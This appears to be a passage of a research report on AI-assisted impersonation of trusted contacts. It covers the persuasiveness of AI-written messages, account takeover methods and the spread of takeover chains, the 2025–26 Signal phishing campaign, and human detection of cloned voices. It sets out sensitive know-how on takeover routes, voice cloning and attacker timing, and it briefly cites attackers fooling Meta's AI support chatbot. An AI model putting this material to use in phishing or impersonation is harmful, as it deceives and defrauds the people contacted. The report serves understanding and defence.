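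Other studies have found imitation less successful. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a similar project, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the person was to have written them. Current methods failed the test when acquaintances judged the replies but did much better when strangers did. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that models given a few samples of someone's writing could partly copy their style in news and email but struggled with informal blogs and forums. They may have the same trouble with messages between siblings, which are also very informal.

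The Individual Turing Test also found that training a model further on someone's messages captured their everyday style better, while having it look up relevant old messages captured their opinions and preferences better. Someone posing as Daniel and trying to persuade Ruth needs both, because if Daniel has spent years complaining about privatised railways, a message in his exact style that argued for selling the water company would still sound wrong.

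The chats in *IMPersona* and *Who are you?* used models from 2024, so current models would probably do better. The participants were also looking for an impostor, and Ruth is not. In *IMPersona*, that expectation led them to reject the real person almost three times in ten. But an imitation would have many more chances to make a mistake in a campaign that lasted until polling day than in three or even ten minutes of chat.

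### What if the text sounds like AI?

Ruth might notice that the message sounds like a chatbot wrote it and still not suspect that someone has stolen Daniel's account, because she might assume he asked an AI system for help. How persuasive the message is would then depend on whether people discount arguments they believe a machine wrote.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The effect was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval −2.9 to +0.8 points), and practically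 the same with the AI label as with no label. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so the null result wasn't due to people ignoring it.

Earlier studies are more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which readers judged identical arguments to be less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. In another, the AI label made the source seem less competent but did not change whether people meant to use its advice. Labels may affect what people say about a text more than the opinions they hold after reading it, which would reconcile these results with those of Gallegos and colleagues.

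The comparison, though, was with a policy expert. People value an expert's message for its content, which a machine can supply, but they value a personal message, such as one from a brother, partly because someone took the trouble to write it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) cites an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had used AI. If Daniel's name persuades Ruth because she thinks he cared enough to write to her, obvious AI text would weaken that effect. Gallegos and colleagues themselves expect that a penalty for AI authorship could appear with more personal, human-sounding messages.

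Readers may also become less sensitive to style as more people use AI to tidy up their writing. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* finds that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of AI. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) reports that an AI rewrite can make a message hard to trace to its author and hard for AI-text detectors to flag. If Daniel already runs his longer messages through an assistant, Ruth has little reason to find a polished one odd.

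### Would the two effects add up?

No published experiment appears to have measured opinions while varying both who seems to have sent an argument and whether an AI system wrote it. The two effects could add up, strengthen each other, or weaken each other. The numbers below are made up to illustrate these three possibilities, and show the change in Ruth's opinion in points.

| Apparent sender and text (invented numbers) | Add up | Strengthen | Clash |
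|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, ordinary text | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stranger, AI-written text | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Friend, ordinary text | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Friend, AI-written text | 9 | 12 | 5 |

The quantity of interest is the interaction, which is how much more the AI-written text gains under a friend's name than under a stranger's:

interaction = (friend, AI − friend, ordinary) − (stranger, AI − stranger, ordinary)

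When the effects add up, this is (9 − 6) − (6 − 3) = 0. When they strengthen each other it is +3, and when they clash it is −4. In the clash column, the persuader would have done better using only the friend's name or only the AI-written text than using both.

A friend's name and AI-written text could strengthen each other's effects just because more people read a friend's message. Suppose half of people read a stranger's message, everyone reads a friend's, and the name has no other effect. Doubling the readers then doubles the effect, from 3 points to 6 for the ordinary text and from 6 to 12 for the AI-written text, as in the middle column. Experiments that pay people to read would not show this.

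The friend's name could also add something, but less than the full 3 points. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual, logical text may be credible whoever seems to have written it. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments seldom noticed false claims, even from strangers. If readers already accept most of what a well-informed stranger tells them, they have less doubt for a trusted name to remove.

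The most persuasive text will probably clash with the friend's usual style if the sender pastes it in unchanged. A brother who usually writes two lines about parking would be out of character sending 300 words on bond yields, and Francia and colleagues' participants grew suspicious over much smaller oddities of tone. The sender could also lose more than a few points of opinion change, because once Ruth phones Daniel to ask about the message, he can change his password and warn everyone else.

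A careful sender would write shorter messages, and the 2026 experiments give a rough idea of how much less persuasive that would make them. Limiting the AI to about 50 words a message reduced its effect from 14 points to 10. That was still about twice the effect ordinary people had, and participants rated the slower, briefer AI as more human-like. If Daniel is about as persuasive as an ordinary person, an AI system could keep to the debaters' message length and still argue better than he does. This is only suggestive, because the AI in the experiments had several messages to make its case and didn't have to imitate anyone.

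For a careful sender, a friend's name and AI-written text would probably persuade better together than either would alone, but the combined effect would be smaller than the sum of the two. Where researchers have measured it, the friend's name seems to have only a modest effect on belief. AI-written text is somewhat less persuasive when it has to be brief, and Bethany and colleagues saw no sign that the two strengthen each other. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts, so the real Daniel might be as persuasive as an AI that argues under its own name.

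### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test the combination of machine-written text and a friend's name without impersonating anyone by recruiting pairs of friends who both agree to take part. One friend, the sender, picks an issue that the two have never discussed and on which he has a firm view. He writes a short argument for his view, and an AI system writes another for the same side. He then reads the AI's argument, corrects anything he thinks is wrong and agrees to put his name to it.

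The other friend receives one of the two texts. The researchers also show both texts to a stranger who holds the same view. If he agrees to endorse them, they send the texts under his name to people in other pairs. This fills the remaining cells of the two-by-two design, and means that friend and stranger send exactly the same words. Recipients rate their opinion beforehand, straight afterwards and a month later. They also say whether the message sounded like the person who sent it, which would help to identify a clash. A control group reads about something unrelated.

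Recipients would know from the consent form that an AI system might have drafted some of the messages, which could make them warier than Ruth. Any added wariness would affect all four cells, so it should distort the comparison between them less than it distorts the overall level.

The experiment would need about 4,000 recipients. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed 500 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two labels. An interaction compares four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance, so detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 1,000 people in each of the four groups. Testing a long AI-written text against a short one in the friend's own style would add another 2,000 recipients.

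The senders would still stand by their messages, whereas Daniel would deny his. Researchers could partly reproduce the effect of a denial by telling recipients, after the last rating, which texts an AI system had written, and then asking for their opinion again.

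## How are accounts taken over, and how does one takeover lead to the next?

Intruders usually get into an account by tricking its owner, then use the owner's name to trick people in the contact list. Whether the chain of takeovers grows or dies out depends mostly on how many contacts each account has and what share of them fall for the message. In the largest study to follow takeovers from one account to another, most takeovers led to no others that the researchers could find. But someone who wants to change opinions doesn't need the chain to grow, because they can write to every contact of a stolen account without taking over the contacts' accounts.

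### Ways to lose an account

A thief who has someone's password can log in and read whatever the account stores. Many services now ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message, so some thieves capture the login session instead. Once a user has logged in, the website gives the browser a token so that the user doesn't have to enter the password on every page. Anyone who copies the token can act as the user until the session ends.

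Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp tie each account to a phone number. When someone sets up the account on a new phone, the app sends a verification code to that number, and an intruder who talks the owner into sharing the code can take over the account. The intruder may instead trick the owner into linking the intruder's device to the account. Some criminals persuade the phone company to move the owner's number to their own SIM card, so they receive the codes directly. Impostors can also exploit account recovery, the procedure for people who have lost their login, as the pro-Iranian attackers of June 2026 did when they got past Meta's AI support chatbot.

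| How the owner loses control | What the intruder gets | What the owner may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | The stored messages and contacts, and the ability to write as the owner | A login alert, or a lockout if the intruder changes the password |
| Captured session | Whatever the owner's browser could reach, until the session ends | Often nothing |
| Surrendered code or PIN (Signal) | Contacts and new messages, but no earlier ones | The app stops working |
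| Linked device (Signal) | Contacts, new messages and the last 45 days of old ones | An unfamiliar entry in the list of devices |
| Hijacked phone number | Calls and texts to that number, including codes for other accounts | The phone loses its signal |
| Account recovery | Whatever the account holds, once the provider resets the login | A reset notice, or a password that no longer works |

The two Signal rows follow BfV and BSI's *Phishing über Messengerdienste* (2026), a joint warning from Germany's domestic intelligence service and its cybersecurity agency. The differences between the rows matter to someone who wants to write as Daniel. An intruder who gets in with a surrendered code can't read anything the siblings wrote before the takeover. Ruth's own phone still shows their old conversation, so she would see one continuous thread, while the intruder would know nothing about their mother's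 hip. Her app would also show that Daniel's security number had changed, which happens when someone sets up the account on another phone.

An intruder who links a device to the account doesn't lock the victim out and gets six weeks of conversation to imitate. To read four years of messages, the intruder would need the backup key or access to an email account, where old messages normally stay on the provider's server. The FBI and CISA warn that the backup key remains valid even if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number. The victim has to generate a new key to replace it, and that doesn't affect a backup the intruder has already downloaded.

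According to *Phishing via Messenger-Dienste insbesondere Signal* (2026), an official German guide for victims, the owner of a fully taken-over Signal account cannot regain control of it, and Signal cannot delete it. If this happened to Daniel, he could only open a new account and ask his contacts to block the old one. For a while, Ruth might have both accounts on her phone under Daniel's name, with the impostor controlling the one that has their long message history.

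### How hijackers worked in the early 2010s

The best description of what intruders do inside an account is more than ten years old. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) covers manual hijacking of Google accounts between 2011 and 2014. In manual hijacking, a person rather than a program works through the stolen account. In 2012 and 2013, Google saw about nine cases a day per million active users, including some that it stopped early, or roughly one user in 300 over a year.

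The researchers entered 200 fake logins on phishing pages, and hijackers tried to use 20% of them within half an hour and 50% within seven hours. Once inside a real account, hijackers spent an average of three minutes deciding whether it was worth exploiting. They searched the mailbox, most often for "wire transfer", and looked through the contacts to see how many people they could target. If the account seemed worthless, they left. Otherwise they spent another 15 to 20 minutes on it. Google briefly watched five hijackers and found that they kept a daily schedule, took lunch at the same hour and mostly had weekends off.

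Of 200 malicious messages sent from the stolen accounts, 65% asked the owner's contacts for money and 35% were phishing. In a typical request for money, the hijacker posed as the owner and said he had been mugged on holiday and needed a loan to get home. The muggers had supposedly taken his phone too, which gave the contact a reason not to call.

Between October 2011 and November 2012, the hijackers moved from locking owners out towards hiding from them. The share who changed the account's recovery options fell from 60% to 21%, after Google had made it easier for owners to restore what a hijacker had changed or deleted. By November 2012, hijackers had set a reply address on 26% of stolen accounts. This address often belonged to a lookalike account, with a small typo in the name or a different email provider. The hijacker could therefore keep impersonating the owner in a conversation that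 began in the real account, even after the owner had recovered it.

To find out whether hijackers went after their victims' contacts, the researchers compared 3,000 people from the contact lists of hijacked accounts with 3,000 random active users. Over the next 60 days, hijackers took over accounts in the first group at 36 times the rate in the second.

The widely quoted figure of 36 is imprecise. At nine hijackings per million users a day, one would expect only one or two among the 3,000 random users in the comparison group over 60 days, so the true ratio could be far from 36 in either direction. A rate 36 times higher would still mean that only about 2% of the contacts lost their accounts in that time.

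Some of the difference may also arise because a victim's contacts often study or work in the same place as the victim and get the same phishing emails from outside. In another of the study's samples, more than 99% of the addresses people typed into phishing forms belonged to American universities and colleges, which the researchers attributed to weaker spam filters. But the hijackers were plainly writing to contacts, and a difference this large is hard to explain by shared exposure alone.

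### How often does one stolen work account lead to another?

Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, looked for cases in which one takeover led directly to another. They studied 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. Using victims' reports and a detection program, they found 154 hijacked accounts in 33 organisations. They had picked 23 of the 92 organisations because these already had reports of lateral phishing. The other 69 were a random sample, so they are a better guide to how common it was. Ten of them (14%) had at least one incident in the seven months.

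The 154 accounts sent phishing emails to about 101,000 people, of whom 41,740 worked at the same organisation as the account's owner. Most of the attackers made little use of the owner's relationships. From 63 accounts, they wrote mostly to people with no close connection to the owner, and from 39, they wrote to colleagues across the organisation, few of whom the owner had recently emailed. Only 44 accounts sent the phishing email to at least a third of the people the owner had written to in the previous month.

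The attackers made even less use of the old emails. Of 180 incidents, 13 (7%) involved emails that clearly drew on details about the recipient or the organisation, and three involved emails that addressed recipients by name. The rest mostly announced a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. Some attackers answered colleagues who wrote back to ask whether the email was genuine, and deleted the exchange so that the account's owner wouldn't see it. If Ruth asks Daniel in the same chat whether he wrote the message, the attacker may reply as Daniel and say yes.

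Ho and colleagues counted one takeover as the cause of another if a coworker received the phishing email and then sent clearly related phishing, usually within two days. By this test, 17 of the 154 accounts (11%) led to at least 23 more takeovers. The median rate among those 17 was one new account for every 542 coworkers emailed. The overall rate for all the attackers was about one for every 1,800.

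At Indiana University, by contrast, 72% of students entered a working password after receiving a forged email that appeared to come from a friend. Part of the difference arises because Ho and colleagues didn't count victims outside the organisation, or those whose accounts the attackers didn't use for more phishing. The Indiana researchers also chose a real friend of each student as the apparent sender, whereas most of the attackers in 2018 sent the same text to hundreds of people, many of whom had perhaps never dealt with the sender.

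### The Signal and WhatsApp campaign

Attackers chose their targets much more carefully in a 2025 and 2026 campaign against Signal and WhatsApp users, which grew out of earlier operations in Ukraine. The Record's *Kremlin hackers attempting to compromise Signal, WhatsApp accounts globally* reports that Google's security researchers warned in 2025 about Russian attempts to compromise accounts on Signal, which many Ukrainian soldiers, politicians and journalists used. In one case, Russian military hackers took phones captured on the battlefield and linked their Signal accounts to the hackers' own systems.

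In January 2026 the German news site netzpolitik.org reported that many journalists had received messages from senders posing as "Signal Support", who warned of suspicious activity and asked for a verification code or PIN. BfV and BSI issued their warning about a week later. According to *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* (Reuter, 2026), security researchers at Amnesty International saw the attackers' database, which held more than 13,700 phone numbers in January. These belonged to potential victims, and the figure doesn't show how many of them gave up a code.

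Reuter cites media reports that two German ministers and the president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, fell for the messages. In March, the Dutch Ministry of Defence confirmed that the victims also included Dutch government employees, and later that month the FBI and CISA put the worldwide total in the thousands.

The attackers then used the accounts they had taken over to reach more people. *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026), an investigation for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, describes the case of Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service. After the attackers took over his account, some of his contacts received an invitation to a WhatsApp channel, which led to another phishing site. Reuter reports that the attackers generally copied each victim's contacts and sent them new messages. The German guide for victims describes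 two kinds of approach, one from fake support staff and one from a person the target knows, whose account the attackers already control.

Intruders could also stay in a victim's group chats. The Dutch Ministry of Defence says intruders sometimes renamed a stolen account "Deleted account" to avoid attention. The German guide adds that an intruder who has seen a group's invitation link can rejoin with a new account after an administrator removes the old one.

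Signal announced in May that it would show extra warnings when someone messages a user for the first time from an unknown number. These warnings should help against fake support staff, but they won't flag a message from an existing contact's hijacked account.

A new wave followed in the autumn. In October a French lawyer, Guillaume Champeau, received a message that seemed to come from a good friend with whom he often discussed politics, inviting him to a Telegram group about events affecting critical infrastructure. In November about half a dozen journalists got messages in the name of a German colleague, asking for their views on choosing Europe's negotiators for talks about Ukraine. Hock (2026), in *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger*, reports that links in the messages were meant to get the recipients to add the attackers' device to their Telegram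 accounts. It is unclear whether anyone did.

These later messages used the names of real people and of a French pro-Ukrainian organisation, but Hock reports nothing to show that they came from those people's own accounts. On present evidence they were impersonation, while the messages to Freytag von Loringhoven's contacts followed a real takeover. Recipients can find the two hard to tell apart. A takeover can also lead to later impersonation, because an attacker can learn from the stolen account's contact list whose name to use with whom.

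Governments and journalists have blamed Russia for the campaign, on different grounds. The Dutch services attributed it to Russian state hackers without naming an agency. The FBI and CISA blamed Russian intelligence services in March, and in June they specified officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and others working for the military services. Germany's BfV and BSI were more cautious, calling the attacker "probably" state-controlled. Reuter notes that by early May the German government had not formally named a country, although government sources were telling reporters it was Russia. A later notice to German defence companies, Verfassungsschutz Sachsen's *Sicherheits- und Verteidigungsbranche als Zielfläche* (2026), states only that partner countries attribute the campaign to Russia.

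As of late March, none of these authorities had published evidence, but CORRECTIV did. Its reporters traced the fake WhatsApp invitation to a Russian hosting company and to Defisher, a phishing program advertised on Russian hacker forums for just under $700. They found no direct evidence of state involvement, and because anyone can buy Defisher, its use is weak evidence of who was responsible. Their case became stronger in June, when the FBI announced that it had seized 26 web addresses it attributes to Russian intelligence. Bernhard (2026), in *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche*, found signs of Defisher on at least six of them, and some were on the list CORRECTIV had published in March.

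The evidence linking the autumn wave to Russia comes from press reports and from an unnamed civil-society group that analysed the messages for CORRECTIV. The group found that the French and German attacks used the same infrastructure and custom program. A related site showed a fake vote on children's drawings, a trick that Ukraine's cybersecurity agency considers typical of one of the groups the FBI has named.

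The German agencies suspect the aim was espionage. Several of the messages were about politics, but these reports give no sign that the attackers were trying to change anyone's mind.

### When does a chain of takeovers keep going?

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. For stolen accounts, it is the average number of further takeovers that one takeover causes:

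reproduction number = contacts reached × share who succumb

If each takeover reaches 150 contacts and 1% of them lose their own accounts, each takeover leads on average to 150 × 0.01 = 1.5 more. This average is called the reproduction number. At 1.5, the second round brings an average of 2.25 takeovers and the tenth about 58. If only 0.5% of contacts lose their accounts, the reproduction number is 0.75, so each round is on average smaller than the last, and the average chain ends after four accounts, counting the first. The rounds grow on average only if the reproduction number is above 1, which with 150 contacts means that more than one in 150 (0.67%) lose their accounts.

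Individual chains vary a lot around these averages. Even at a reproduction number of 1.5, roughly four chains in ten would die out because the first few stolen accounts happened to lead to no others. A reproduction number below 1 is still useful to an attacker who keeps starting new chains. With a list of 13,700 phone numbers, he can trick people directly, and at 0.75 each account he takes this way leads to three more on average.

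So far everyone has had 150 contacts. Suppose instead that half of people have 50 and half have 250. The average is still 150, but the chain now spreads more easily. If contacts are mutual, a person with 250 contacts appears in five times as many contact lists as a person with 50, so phishing from a stolen account is five times as likely to reach him. Of the accounts that attackers reach through someone else's list, five in six therefore have 250 contacts and one in six has 50. Their average is

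(5/6 × 250) + (1/6 × 50) ≈ 217 contacts

The critical share falls to 1 in 217, or about 0.46%, so a success rate of 0.5% is now just high enough to keep the chain going. That rate was too low when everyone had 150 contacts.

| Share who succumb | Reproduction number if everyone has 150 contacts | Reproduction number if half have 50 and half have 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 2.17 |
| 0.5% | 0.75 | 1.08 |
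| Critical share | 0.67% | 0.46% |

Real contact lists are much more uneven than this. n-tv's *Hacker kapern CDU-Konto und schicken Phishing-Mail an Merz* (2026) reports that in October intruders got into the mailbox of a local party manager in Heilbronn and sent fraudulent emails to 6,500 recipients, including Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor. Even at the low rate of one success in 1,800 that Ho and colleagues' figures imply, a mailing of that size would lead to three or four more takeovers.

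The calculation makes the chain look more dangerous than it is because of two assumptions. The first is random mixing, where each new account's contacts are a fresh draw from the whole population. Real contact lists overlap. Ruth and Daniel have the same cousins, so after moving from Daniel's account to Ruth's, an intruder would mostly find people he had already written to. The second assumption is that nobody gives a warning. One colleague who spots the trick can alert everyone else, which may be why many attackers in Ho and colleagues' data hid the list of recipients.

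The model also gives every contact the same chance of falling for the attack. Someone with 6,500 contacts barely knows most of them, so they have less reason to trust him. That would reduce the advantage that uneven contact lists give the attacker.

Ho and colleagues' data provide a rough check. Their 154 hijacked accounts led to 23 known takeovers, or about 0.15 per account. That figure is certainly too low, since more than half of the recipients worked elsewhere and the researchers couldn't see what happened to them. But the chains could sustain themselves only if each takeover led to at least one more on average, which would require nearly seven times as many takeovers as were counted. The chains were probably dying out and being replaced by new attacks from outside.

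Nobody has published a comparable figure for the Signal campaign. Bernhard writes that the campaign in Germany peaked in April. That could mean that warnings stopped one takeover from leading to the next, but it could equally mean that the attackers had run through their list of targets or turned to other countries.

### What automation changes

The hijackers Google studied needed about 20 minutes for a promising account and stopped work in the evening, limits that don't apply to a program. The Amnesty researchers found that the attackers in the Signal campaign were using a tool called ApocalypseZ, which *Russian Hackers Target 13,500 Signal Accounts in Hijacking Campaign* describes as a system for taking over accounts in bulk.

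Cheap personalised text is the change most likely to affect the reproduction number. Ho and colleagues suggest that attackers in 2018 didn't address people by name because they didn't think it worth automating this for hundreds of recipients. A language model can now read the account's old messages and write to each contact separately, and the personalised emails in Czybik and colleagues' study cost about three cents each. Sommestad and Karlzén estimated, from pooled results, that adapting an email made people 1.5 times as likely to fall for it. If that held for takeovers, a success rate of 0.5% would become 0.75%, and the reproduction number with 150 contacts would rise from 0.75 to about 1.1, so a chain of takeovers that would have died out could grow instead. However, most phishing experiments measure clicks, and many people who click stop before they give up a code.

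The attacker also has to work quickly, before the owner recovers the account. In a sample of 5,000 stolen Google accounts that owners recovered, half were recovered within 13 hours. A hijacker writing each message himself may not reach many contacts in that time, unless he sends everyone the same text. A program could send 150 different messages in a few minutes and then answer the replies.

Automation also gives defenders more to notice. The hijackers Google studied tried fewer than ten accounts from each internet address, apparently to blend in with ordinary users. That would be harder with a program working through thousands of accounts. Automation doesn't change how many contacts each person has or how much contact lists overlap.

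### Persuasion without further takeovers

All of this concerns an attacker who needs the next victim to hand something over. An attacker who wants to change opinions about the water company only needs Ruth to read the message. If he has Daniel's account and Daniel has 150 contacts, he can reach 150 people even with a reproduction number of zero, meaning that none of them loses an account. A thousand stolen accounts with 150 contacts each would reach up to 150,000 people, or fewer if the contacts overlap. A public figure's account can have more followers than that. The operation known as Ghostwriter posted political material from the hijacked accounts of Polish politicians.

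A purely persuasive message is also harder to filter. Ho and colleagues' program caught 87% of the known lateral phishing in their data, with fewer than four false alarms per million emails, but it looked for emails that contained a suspicious link and went to many people. An argument about water bills doesn't need a link, and a language model can reword it for each reader so that every copy is different.

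The persuader's main difficulty is that one of Daniel's friends may tell him about the message. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 2% chance of mentioning it to him within the first day, by phone or in person. If the message goes to ten people, the chance that at least one tells him is 18%. If it goes to all 150, the chance is 95%. Writing to everyone at once therefore makes sense only if a day is enough for the persuader's purpose, as it might be just before a vote. For a longer campaign, he would have to steal more accounts and write to only a few people from each.

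A fraudster has the same difficulty, but exposure ends his scheme. An argument can keep spreading after Daniel has his account back, because readers who found it convincing may have passed it on. Forwarding has its own reproduction number. If one reader in ten sent the message to 15 others, that number would be 1.5, as high as in the first takeover example, without any of these readers giving up a password.

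## Can people recognise a cloned voice, even of someone they know well?

A cloned voice lets someone pose as Daniel without access to his accounts. In listening experiments, people usually accept a good clone as the person it copies, and they are only somewhat better than chance at telling real voices from synthetic ones. But nearly all of these experiments used voices the listeners didn't know. Ruth has heard her brother's voice all her life, and researchers have barely tested how much that familiarity would help her.

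### How a voice clone is made

Voice cloning has two basic steps. One model turns a recording of the speaker into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that captures what sets the voice apart. A second model uses the embedding to turn written text into speech that sounds like the speaker. Two recordings of the same person should give similar embeddings. Researchers usually measure the similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge.

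A voice can be cloned from a short recording. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people using only each person's recorded answers to two prompts. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month.

A slower method is to train a model further on one person's speech. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, did this for four newsreaders. They took at least an hour of each newsreader's speech from YouTube, removed music and noise, and split the speech into clips of about six seconds. They then trained an open-source model on the clips, using software that requires no expert skill. An intruder in Daniel's account might find years of voice messages to use in the same way.

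A clone made this way supplies only the sound, so a person or a language model still has to write what Daniel would say. In a related technique, voice conversion, the impostor speaks and software changes his voice into the target's, so much of the timing and emphasis remains the impostor's.

### Is it him, and is it human?

A listener can judge both whose voice they are hearing and whether it is human. A clone might sound perfectly human but like somebody else, or it might be unmistakable as the person it imitates but sound somewhat metallic.

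Barrington and colleagues put the two questions to separate groups of about 300 people. In the identity study, participants heard two clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't mention that some of the voices were synthetic.

| Pair of clips | How often the median participant answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
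| A real clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding speakers | 11% |

The last row shows that participants weren't simply answering "same" to everything.

In the other study, participants heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and when speech was unscripted (answers to open questions) rather than scripted (sentences read aloud). In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones.

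Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This may work better for confirming that a caller is genuine than for detecting a clone. In the main study, every participant judged the same six clips correctly, but all six were real. Five were unscripted and contained ums, mouth clicks and background noise.

### Why did clones do worse in a later study?

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. When listeners compared a real recording with a clone of the same speaker, they answered "different people" 41% of the time. The median participant in Barrington and colleagues' study gave that answer 17% of the time.

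Much of the gap seems to come from the real recordings rather than the clones. Tang and Groh's listeners also answered "different people" 31% of the time when both recordings were real and came from one speaker. Replacing a real recording with a clone therefore added about 10 percentage points. In the earlier study it added about 17, so the later clones may even have been closer to the real voices. (The comparison is rough, because one study reports medians and the other averages.)

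The speakers in Barrington and colleagues' study recorded all their clips through the same web application, probably with the same microphone. Tang and Groh took their real recordings from interviews and podcasts, where a person can sound quite different from one occasion to the next. When both clips came from a single recording, the share of "different people" answers fell to 9.5%. Tang and Groh also made each clone from one recording and compared it with another, so the clone may have reflected differences between the two occasions.

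The later task was harder in other ways. About two thirds of the judgements involved morphs, which blend two people's voices, and hearing so many ambiguous voices may have made listeners reluctant to answer "same". Listeners also mistook two different real speakers for one person 26% of the time. The studies used different cloning services too, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

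An impostor can generate several versions of a message and send the one that sounds most like the person he is impersonating, so the best clone he can make matters more than the average. For 58% of Tang and Groh's clones, most listeners accepted the voice as the speaker's. Most listeners rejected another 26%, and the vote was tied on the rest.

### A voice is not a fingerprint

A person's voice varies a lot, which helps explain why listeners have trouble with real recordings. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that emotion, stress, tiredness, illness and the person being spoken to all affect the voice. Pilots in a flight simulator, for instance, spoke louder and at a higher pitch when they had more to think about. Voices also change over decades. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels in her Christmas broadcasts moved towards a more mainstream pronunciation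 between the 1950s and the early 1970s.

Different people can sound alike. Yang and colleagues conclude that a voice gives probabilistic evidence of who is speaking, and that current evidence doesn't support the idea that everyone has a unique, stable "voiceprint".

That idea became popular in the 1960s. During the Second World War, researchers at Bell Laboratories had studied whether spectrograms (pictures of the energy in speech at each frequency over time) could identify speakers on enemy radio. Their classified report was cautious and treated the voice as variable. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta promoted a simpler method, comparing spectrograms of ten common words by eye, and reported that it was right 99.65% of the time.

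In a later study of almost 35,000 comparisons, examiners made more errors. Under conditions meant to resemble forensic work, they wrongly matched different speakers about 6% of the time and wrongly ruled out the right speaker about 13% of the time. American courts disagreed about whether to admit such evidence, and by the late 1990s the method had largely disappeared. The word "voiceprint" is still used in commercial products and in US federal law, which lists it as an example of unique biometric data.

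Modern software recognises speakers far more reliably than people do, but that doesn't protect it from clones. Tang and Groh tested eleven speech models on pairs of real recordings. The best four had equal error rates below 2%, which is the error rate at the threshold where a model wrongly accepts different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the right one. They then replaced the second recording with a clone and counted the clone as a correct match for the person it copied. The four models' error rates rose only to between 3% and 5%, so at the equal-error threshold they would accept at least 95% of clones as the real speaker. Tang and Groh warn that a bank's voice login would probably accept even some clones that human listeners would hear as someone else.

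### Worse hearing or more suspicion?

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 online game in which players hear a clip, decide whether it is real or fake, and then learn the answer.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Speech synthesis systems | 13 | 138 |
| Fake clips judged correctly | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips judged correctly | 72.7% | 64.1% |

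Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of real speech, not worse at hearing the flaws in fakes. Signal detection theory provides a way to check this because it distinguishes between how well people can tell real speech from fake and how readily they call speech fake.

Suppose every clip sounds somewhat artificial to the listener. Fakes sound more artificial on average, but some real clips sound more artificial than some fakes. The listener answers "fake" whenever a clip's artificiality passes some threshold. A listener who lowers the threshold will catch more fakes but also reject more real voices, without hearing any better. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average artificiality of real and fake clips, in standard deviations. At zero, the listener can't tell real clips from fakes.

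The calculation uses the hit rate, which is the share of fakes called fake, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real clips called fake. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

2021: z(0.729) − z(0.273) = 0.61 − (−0.60) = 1.21

2026: z(0.712) − z(0.359) = 0.56 − (−0.36) = 0.92

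Players got worse at telling real from fake, and they also became more inclined to answer "fake". The usual measure of this inclination is the criterion, which is minus half the sum of the two z values. It is zero for a neutral listener and negative for one who leans towards "fake". It fell from about 0 in 2021 to −0.10 in 2026. With their lower sensitivity and a neutral threshold, the 2026 players would have correctly identified about 68% of each kind of clip. They caught 71% of the fakes only because they answered "fake" more often.

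Neither change necessarily means that people changed. The 2026 fakes came from more and newer systems, which would lower sensitivity even if everyone's hearing stayed the same. The real clips came from different collections, and some may have sounded odder. The players had also chosen to play, so the two groups may differ.

The game may have made players more suspicious. Müller and Choong designed it so that half of the clips would be real, but players' overall accuracy of 68.7% is much closer to their accuracy on fakes than on real clips, which implies that about 65% of the clips they judged were fake. Because players learned the answer after every clip, they could have learned to expect a fake. If the 2021 game had a more even mix, some of the growing distrust would be an effect of the game.

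An impostor can also choose which system to use. Players caught about three quarters of the fakes from some types of system but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, nearly the same rate Barrington and colleagues found with ElevenLabs.

### Scam scripts and distracted listeners

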